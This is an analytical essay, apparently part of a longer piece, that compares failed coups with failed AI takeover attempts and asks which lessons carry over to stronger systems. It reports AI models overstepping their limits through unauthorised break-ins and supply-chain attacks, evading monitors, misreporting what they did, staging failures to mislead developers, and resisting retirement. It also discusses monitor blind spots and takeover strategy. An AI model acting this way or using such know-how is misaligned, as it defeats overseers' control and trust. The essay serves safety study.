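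Rival forces also make failure more dangerous. De Bruin found that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but do so more often where a rival armed force exists. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but its 1965 coup turned into a civil war, and the United States sent troops. An AI system that meets resistance halfway through a takeover attempt might likewise do more damage than one that wins quickly or gives up at the start.

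### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey's failed coup is the best-known recent case in which an expected purge may have determined when the plotters acted. The army had forced out several elected governments since 1960, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, which came to power in November 2002, tried to prevent another coup. *Keeping the Soldiers at Bay* compares its methods with those of earlier governments. Between 2008 and 2013, mass trials jailed hundreds of officers, partly on forged evidence. Many of their posts went to followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who was then an ally of the government. The alliance collapsed in 2013. Earlier coup-proofing had thus helped to promote the people the government later blamed for the coup.

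Officers expected Turkey's Supreme Military Council to remove many suspected Gülen supporters when it met in early August 2016. An EU intelligence assessment, reported by The Times in January 2017, concluded that this expected purge had prompted the July coup attempt. According to the assessment, Gülen probably did not order the coup himself, and the plotters also included other opponents of the government and opportunists.

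According to Turkish prosecutors, the plotters meant to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July. On the afternoon of the 15th, an army major told the intelligence service about part of the plan. Commanders closed the airspace and ordered troops to stay in their barracks. The plotters went ahead about five hours early, so their tanks blocked a bridge over the Bosphorus on a Friday evening while the streets were still busy.

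During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and had a presenter read out their statement. Jets bombed the parliament and the headquarters of the police special forces, where they killed more than 40 officers. Commandos went to capture President Erdoğan at his holiday hotel, but he had already left. He appeared on live television by video call on a journalist's phone and asked people to go into the streets and resist, and thousands did. By morning the coup had failed. About 250 people had died, not counting the plotters.

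Much of this fits the hardening claim. The plotters acted about two weeks before a known date when they expected to lose their positions, as the timing models predict. The leak then made them act even earlier, at a worse hour. The police, who had good reason to fear a military government, fought back, as De Bruin's account would predict.

The defences were much less impressive in detail. Although the intelligence service had several hours' warning, Erdoğan later said he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law. If the commandos had reached his hotel sooner, the coup that the expected purge provoked could have succeeded.

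Other deadlines have had varied results. In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group, refused, and on 23 June he sent his men towards Moscow. They stopped the next day. Prigozhin said he had acted because Wagner would cease to exist on 1 July, and that he had not meant to overthrow the government. An AI system might similarly resist retirement without wanting control of anything else. Idi Amin, by contrast, did want power, and in January 1971 he overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, who was abroad and had been trying to remove him from command of the army.

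### After a failed coup

Rulers who survive a coup usually purge their opponents. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, predicted that these rulers would remove both known and potential rivals, and that those who purged more harshly would stay in power longer. Later researchers cite the study as early evidence that purges help rulers stay in power, although a ruler strong enough to carry out a harsh purge might have stayed in power anyway.

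Turkey's government suspended about 2,700 judges within a day of the coup attempt. By the end of July it had dismissed about 150 generals and admirals, roughly two in five. During a two-year state of emergency it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, many of whom had no known part in the coup. Erdoğan called the attempt "a gift from God", and in April 2017 he narrowly won a referendum that gave the presidency much greater powers.

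Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin found that this kind of outcome is common in dictatorships. Their data cover 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* sets out the four reasons they give:

- A failed coup alerts the ruler to threats from inside the government.
- It shows who stayed loyal.
- It frightens the remaining elite into rallying round.
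- It makes the ruler look strong, which deters the next challenger.

After officers tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 1975, for example, he cut Libya's ruling council from 12 members to five and abolished it in 1977. Other scholars expected failed coups to push rulers towards reform. Research on African cases suggests that failed coups often move a country faster in the direction it was already heading, whether towards democracy or away from it.

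The aftermath of failed coups is an awkward precedent for people who hope that a failed AI takeover would lead to wise reforms, because rulers mostly learned how to keep power. An AI company might similarly use an incident to justify greater secrecy or to ask the government to restrict its competitors. It might also continue on its existing course, as when OpenAI spent its September pause mainly on better containment.

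A failed coup gives a ruler a good moment to strengthen defences. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, collected data on military purges under 438 dictators from 1969 to 2003 and found that coups, including failed ones, briefly weaken the elite's ability to act together against a ruler. The ruler can then take steps that would normally provoke a revolt. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) likewise starts from research suggesting that the success of coup-proofing depends on its timing. AI companies could similarly prepare costly safeguards in advance and introduce them straight after an incident. But the failure might not affect other misaligned systems, and the safeguards would then still give them a reason to strike early.

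Coups also tend to recur. In a 1990 study of 121 countries between 1950 and 1982, John Londregan and Keith Poole found that a country that had had one coup was more likely to have another, especially if it was poor. They called this the "coup trap". They studied coups that removed a government, so the finding may not apply to failed attempts. Still, repeated failures did not put an end to attempts in Bolivia, which had 11 successful coups and 12 failed ones between 1950 and 1984.

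The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that armies organised to prevent coups fight badly, because their rulers promote officers for loyalty, restrict joint training and keep commanders from talking to one another. Iraq's army performed poorly against Iran in the 1980s until defeats persuaded Saddam Hussein to relax some of these controls. Similarly, a company that splits its AI systems into separate groups that watch one another would work more slowly, and it would feel most pressure to relax the rules when a competitor was ahead.

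Precautions against coups may encourage rebellion. Jonathan Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, notes that regular armies often decay under coup-proofing, while the specially trained units around the ruler remain strong. He argues that this leads to rebellion mainly when the risk of a coup is high, because a nervous ruler keeps the strong units nearby. Defenders of AI companies face a similar choice if they have too few skilled staff to both monitor their own models and protect outside networks.

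### Where the comparison breaks down

Coup plotters have to recruit people, and any recruit may talk, as the major who went to Turkish intelligence did. If 20 people know about a plot and each has an independent 3% chance of revealing it, there is a 46% chance that somebody will. An AI system may need no recruits, or may work with copies of itself that have the same aims. Hardened defences could then lead to fewer leaks, and so fewer hurried attempts, than rulers' precautions have.

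Rulers also understand plotters well. Quinlivan points out that the leaders of Middle Eastern states developed their precautions by adapting the tools that had brought them to power. They knew which barracks and radio stations mattered because they had once needed to seize them. AI developers have no such experience of AI takeover, so a system might find a route that nobody has guarded.

The plotters who follow a failed coup are no cleverer than the ones who carried it out. Powell and Thyne found that the success rate of coups peaked around 1970 and 1980, declined until about 2000, and then rebounded, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. Neither plotters nor governments seem to have gained a lasting advantage. An AI system's successor, however, may be much more capable than the system that failed, and the history of coups offers no evidence about what happens then.

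A successful coup can also be reversed. Bolivia had elected governments again after its 11 successful coups, and the Dominican government that took power in 1963 lasted less than two years. Humans cannot, by definition, undo an AI takeover. A country can survive defences that let half of all coup attempts through, but humanity could not keep control if AI takeover attempts succeeded at anything like that rate.

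Finally, a coup is easy to recognise, partly because the plotters want it to be. They need the rest of the army and government to accept the new rulers quickly, so they put troops on the streets and announce on television that they are in charge. An AI system that could control what it needed without anyone's consent would have no reason to announce a takeover.

Even so, people disagree about failed coups. Millions watched Turkey's live, but doubts about it began within days. Gülen denied involvement and suggested that it might have been staged. Johannes Hahn, the EU commissioner then responsible for relations with Turkey, said the speed of the arrests made it look as if the government had prepared its lists beforehand. The government probably had, since it was planning a purge for August, so the lists are weak evidence of staging.

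Governments' claims to have stopped a plot before it began are harder still to check. In October 2000 Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Powell and Thyne left the case out of their data because they exclude plots in which nobody openly tried to take power. They do this partly because a government can invent a plot to justify repression. A company that said it had caught a misaligned AI system before it did any harm would be making the same kind of claim. It would need to let outsiders examine the system and its records, and even then people who suspected the company of seeking publicity might not believe it.

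## Whether lessons from a weaker system's failure hold for stronger ones

A failed takeover attempt is a useful warning only if its lessons hold for the systems people face when they act on them, which may be much more capable than the one that failed. Some lessons are more likely to still apply than others.

### Five kinds of lesson

| What people learn about | Example | How well it should carry over |
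|---|---|---|
| The weakness the system used | Agents escaped through a package server | The repair lasts, but a stronger system may find another way out |
| The signs that gave it away | It copied files at an odd hour | Poorly, since a stronger system can avoid them |
| What it was trying to do | It wanted computers that its developer could not switch off | Fairly well, if developers train the next system in a similar way |
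| How training produced that aim | Developers rewarded results and ignored methods | Very well, but this is the hardest to discover |
| How institutions performed | The company took nine days to notice | Well, unless events move too fast for people to follow |

A repaired weakness stays repaired, but people can easily overestimate how secure the rest of the system is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built to be hard to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, although the institute had not planted a way in. They developed new techniques and built their own tools. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

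Anyone who had watched only Sol would have thought the network was safe. Other models' attacks succeeded partly because a mistake in the network's router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Sol presumably faced the same mistake but could not exploit it, so a weakness that one system fails to exploit can still let another succeed. The test had no human defenders and the developers' safeguards were off, so it does not show that the models could beat an alert security team.

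The signs that expose a weak system are probably the lesson least likely to hold for stronger ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published a closer study of the incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, including a test of whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught them. Its live monitors, which can block an action, did so reliably. But a tool that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitoring model accepted this as true.

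OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Training a model against visible misconduct may also teach it to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it.

Motives should carry over better, but investigators can misread them. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that diagnosis, and it now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways. It thinks they were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, so they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business test after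 describing the practice as unethical.

A company that had acted on the July diagnosis would have repaired its test network and left the models alone. Anthropic needed about two months and several kinds of experiment to reach a better diagnosis. Even then, it could not say how training had produced the behaviour and found no single root cause, although adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

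Lessons about institutions depend least on how capable the next system is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity but left out some it should have included. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in the omitted records. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. A better search procedure will help with the next model too, unless that model can falsify its records.

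### The attempt nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky's main objection to learning from weaker systems is that the first takeover attempt by a system able to win differs from every earlier one. People can study only the failures they survive, and they then have to rely on those lessons in a situation they have never been able to test.

In an online debate with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Yudkowsky gave a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the systems whose failures people can survive and the first system whose success would kill them. People notice earlier versions of twelve of these changes. Researchers anticipate another six and create them deliberately to study them. Nobody foresees the remaining six. If a third of the safeguards that passed earlier tests fail under those six changes, Yudkowsky expects everyone to die.

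Another participant objected that people might survive if two-thirds of their safeguards still worked. That depends on how many of the safeguards people need. Suppose there are five, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working after the changes. If people need all five, their chance of survival is only about 13%. If any one is enough, it is above 99%. A set of monitors, each able to trigger a shutdown, is closer to the second case. But safeguards that a company has tested on the same weak systems may share a blind spot, as layers of network alarms can.

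Shlegeris also thought Yudkowsky's argument was too general. Every safety measure has to work in conditions that differ somewhat from its tests, so Yudkowsky needed to identify which difference matters. Shlegeris thought the important one was whether the AI is working against people. If it is, its good behaviour while it lacks power is weak evidence of what it will do once it has some. If it is not, there is much less reason to expect trouble when takeover becomes possible. On this view, researchers should use weaker systems to learn how to make AI that does not work against people.

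Another participant in the debate compared the problem to a satellite that runs different software in test mode and launch mode, and whose builders can test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode. Engineers can learn from crash-testing a car because the cars they sell are nearly identical to the ones they crash, whereas a highly capable AI may know whether its opportunity to take over is real.

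The same person briefly considered an argument much like the hardening claim. The argument was that before any system has a good chance of taking over, one with perhaps a 1% chance will be reckless enough to try. Developers could learn from the failure and keep correcting their systems until they had one that declined a 1% chance. The person thought this a poor argument, and there is a good reason to agree. A patient misaligned system would also decline a 1% chance, so developers who keep retraining until the attempts stop may end up with a system that waits for a 90% chance.

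### Apollo 1 and the alchemists

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can learn from a failure only if they were already close to success. Their example is the Apollo 1 fire, which NASA's engineers could trace because they understood every component. The engineers concluded that a door had probably rubbed the insulation off a wire near a leaky cooling pipe. The crew could not open the hatch because the controls for releasing the cabin's pressure were behind the flames. After NASA corrected such faults, fifteen of the next sixteen missions worked.

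Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the cause. The alchemists could learn from each new case that something was poisonous, but not which substance to stop using. On this view, a failed takeover attempt would alarm people without helping them build a safer system.

The comparison with alchemy is fair about theory but a little harsh about method. An alchemist without any theory of poisons could still have given up one substance at a time and watched what happened. Anthropic did something similar with the record of the Mythos 5 incident, changing the evidence the model saw at a chosen point and running it again from there. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. This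 is a useful finding about the model's behaviour, and it didn't require understanding how the model works internally.

But the method may not work as well on a stronger system, which might recognise the edited record. It worked here because the researchers could safely rerun the same model thousands of times, and because the model did not appear to be trying to spoil the experiment. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and reported weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

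People may also draw the lesson they already wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking an AI into helping with a biological weapon. Developers might conclude that the AI fell for the trick because it was not intelligent enough, and that they should build a smarter one. As a real example, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

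### Staged failures

AI safety researcher Simon Lermen thinks a clever system could fail on purpose to mislead people. If investigators catch a system attempting takeover, it may have made a mistake or gambled, but it may also have chosen what they would find. For example, it could make repeated attempts and then stop when its developers added some simple instruction. The developers might conclude that the instruction prevents takeover attempts and rely on it when they build a more powerful system.

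In Lermen's other example, a system that has already copied itself to outside servers stages a failed takeover attempt inside the company. The developers pause training of new models, which gives the hidden copy more time before a rival system appears.

How confident developers should be in a fix that appears to work depends on how likely they think the system would be to stop its attempts even if the fix had failed. Suppose they think a new training method has an even chance of removing a system's wish for power, and the attempts stop after they apply it. If a system that still wanted power would stop only 10% of the time, they should now be 91% confident that the method worked. If it would stop 80% of the time, because it wanted them to trust the method, they should be only 56% confident.

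Developers will probably retrain or delete a system that stages a failure, so staging one makes sense only if a copy or successor with similar aims benefits. Hardened networks make hidden copies harder to establish, and a weak system acting in haste has little time to arrange such a deception. Lermen's argument is therefore more persuasive about strong, patient systems than about the premature attempts that hardening is supposed to provoke. Investigators would not know at first which kind of system they had caught.

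A successor could benefit from an earlier failure without being this cunning, because it can read about it. Models learn from published text, and many can search the web. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers can study it, along with an account of which of its monitors would have caught the model and which would have missed it. A misaligned successor could learn from these documents that the company's monitor accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation.

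Secrecy would also have drawbacks, as the nuclear industry found when a warning about a stuck valve never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Developers could share detection methods only with other companies and official investigators, and publish the rest of each incident report. They could also remove these reports from their own training data, but not from the web or from another company's training data.

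### What does carry over

Most repairs to computer networks work against any attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to disconnect from the internet any services that do not need it, repair weaknesses within hours instead of days, and make sure they can isolate and restore a damaged system while essential services keep running. Haigh said that none of this was new, and that the tools to protect the country from both conventional and AI attacks already existed.

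Such repairs also help against the weaker systems that arrive later. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company's most advanced model reveals a way into banks in July, criminals may be able to download a model with similar skills by the following winter. The repair could still stop them even if it no longer stops the company's own next model.

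Reporting rules also carry over to stronger systems. A duty to tell the authorities about an incident within 72 hours works the same way whether the system can do an hour's work or a month's. The rule is less useful when a system can do its damage, or hide it, before the deadline.

The motives behind the 2026 incidents recurred in models from different companies. Anthropic's study found recklessness in pursuit of a task, and OpenAI's July agents had also broken rules to pass a test. In one AI Security Institute exercise, with seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install), and within months it found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempting one too in a simulation. Lessons from one company's model would have been a reasonable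 guide to what another company's might do.

Small steps between models should also help, because fewer things change at once. Suppose each of the six unforeseen changes in Yudkowsky's example has a 10% chance of defeating the safeguards. If all six arrive together in the first system able to win, the chance that the safeguards fail is about 47%. If they arrive one at a time, the first five while systems are still too weak to win, people can repair the damage after each of those five. That leaves a 10% chance that the safeguards fail against a system able to win.

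That calculation assumes people notice each failure when it happens. Shlegeris thinks machine learning does not usually produce many large, sudden changes, but does not expect the changes to arrive comfortably one at a time either. A system could also hide that a safeguard no longer works. Failures would then accumulate unseen, and the small steps would bring little benefit.

### Automated repairs

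Researchers have begun to measure whether a training fix found on one model works on a larger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents read the research literature, devised training methods and tested them on small models in runs of about half an hour. They saw the scores but not the test questions.

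For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been working towards. The selected methods kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents did better, overtaking the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was not equal, because the researchers could not revise their proposals.

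When the agents worked towards a single test instead of three to five different ones, their fixes did not generalise. A single warning shot is rather like a single test, so developers who train a model until it no longer repeats the incident may teach it to avoid only that incident. They would do better to collect or construct many failures of the same kind before deciding what to change.

The results provide much less evidence about hidden aims. The main experiments used models with a few billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable systems, and studied problems that existing tests could already measure. Nobody has a comparable test for a system that behaves well until a takeover would succeed. Chen and colleagues also excluded about 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs because they involved cheating, including attempts to hide a broken rule from the automated reviewer.

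*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three things that could go wrong when companies use AI agents to research harder alignment problems. The agents might sabotage the work, or the work might fail visibly. The agents could also, without any bad intent, make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human colleagues notice, because much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. People would then be confident that the next model was safe when it was not. They could be even more confident if an earlier failure had apparently been fixed.

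### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack software outside the limits of an exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results:

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
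| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented people to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Everything happened in a simulation, with OpenAI's usual blocking tools switched off. The institute warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation.

A tester who had studied only GPT-5.5 would have had no completed attack to learn from. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute used fewer runs for that model. If the true attack rate were 6.3%, twenty runs would include no attack about 27% of the time. A clean result from a weaker model is therefore poor evidence about that model and even poorer evidence about the next one.

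The figures count completed attacks, so they combine willingness with skill, and the jump from 6.3% to 29.2% does not necessarily mean that Astra was nearly five times as willing to attack as Sol. The figures would be the same if both models had tried in 30% of their runs, and Astra had finished nearly all its attacks while Sol finished about a fifth. But the institute also found more unauthorised activity of several kinds from Astra, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Either way, the fault did damage much more often in Astra than in Sol, the model it succeeded.

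Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If developers had decided after an earlier incident that models should ask first, Astra would have looked like a success until somebody checked what it did after asking.

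OpenAI's own results gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The two tests used different situations, so their results can both be right. OpenAI may have corrected the kind of failure it already knew how to measure, while a related kind remained in a situation it had not tested. The institute drew a similar conclusion from its own work, saying that past incidents help testers look for known problems but that finding new ones "remains an urgent and open technical question".

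OpenAI then decided not to release the next version. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

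The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also been unusually persistent. Customers want models that finish difficult jobs, so the pressure that produces this kind of behaviour is likely to remain in later generations. That makes the lesson about motive more likely to hold for those models, but it also makes the problem harder to remove.

The shelved release is good evidence that a company can apply an institutional lesson to a stronger model. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. It is less clear whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model scored about the same on alignment as GPT-6 Astra. The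 new model more often left out obstacles it knew about, and was more often aware that it was being tested.

### How far ahead the next system will be

One common way to measure AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted by how long the task would take a skilled person. The AI Security Institute says that this length has been doubling every few months on its cyber tasks, and that the pace has increased. If the length doubles every D months and people take R months to respond to a failure, the systems they face by then can handle tasks longer by a factor of

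2^(R/D)

Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months. If responding to a failure takes 12 months, systems will by then have gone through three doublings and will handle tasks eight times as long. If it takes three months, the tasks will be only about 1.7 times as long.

The difference could decide whether an attack succeeds. The institute's 32-step network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that can usually complete four-hour tasks would probably fail at it, and so would a successor three months later that could complete tasks of just under seven hours. A successor 12 months later could complete 32-hour tasks and would probably succeed. Task length is only a rough guide, since a model's ability to deceive people may grow faster or more slowly than its ability to finish long tasks.

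Here is how the 2026 responses compare, with a second column for much faster progress.

| Response | Time taken | Task length grows, doubling every 4 months | Task length grows, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| From shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| A fairly quick response | 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
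| Outside auditors under the White House accord, counted from the Hugging Face attack | Nearly 6 months | 2.7 times | About 50 times |
| A slow response | 12 months | 8 times | About 4,100 times |
| Main measures of the SAFE AI Act, if the president signs it in January 2027 | 2 years | 64 times | Too large to mean anything |

To connect these figures with the five steps, suppose each doubling has a 20% chance of making a lesson obsolete. With a doubling every four months, a lesson has about an 85% chance of still holding after a three-month response and a 51% chance after a 12-month one. The 70% chance used for this step in the earlier illustration corresponds to a response of a little over six months, roughly the time the accord's auditors will have needed. With a doubling every month, people would have to respond within about seven weeks to keep the chance at 70%.

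Rapid self-improvement could make even a quick response too slow. Suppose, as in Barak's example, each doubling of task length takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, task length would in theory grow without limit within eight months. A failure at the start would leave time for a three-month response before the first doubling was complete. But if the failure came when a doubling took only one month, all the remaining growth would happen within two months, before a three-month response could be finished.

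AI systems also keep improving between a failure and its discovery. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and task length would have grown about 3.4 times in between if it doubled every four months. The model involved was an early version of one the company had since replaced, with a different mix of training, which is partly why Anthropic gave the case less attention. The gap between the system that failed and the strongest one is larger still if a company uses the strongest only internally, as in July.

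Pausing training can give a developer time to respond to a confirmed attempt before it trains a stronger system, which is the strongest practical argument for making a pause the first response. OpenAI's September pause was long enough to close the ways out of its sandboxes. Chen and colleagues' agents worked fast enough that an automated search for a training fix might also fit into that time. But finding the cause of the misbehaviour can take much longer, as it did in Anthropic's study, and a pause by one company would not stop its competitors from training a stronger system in the meantime.
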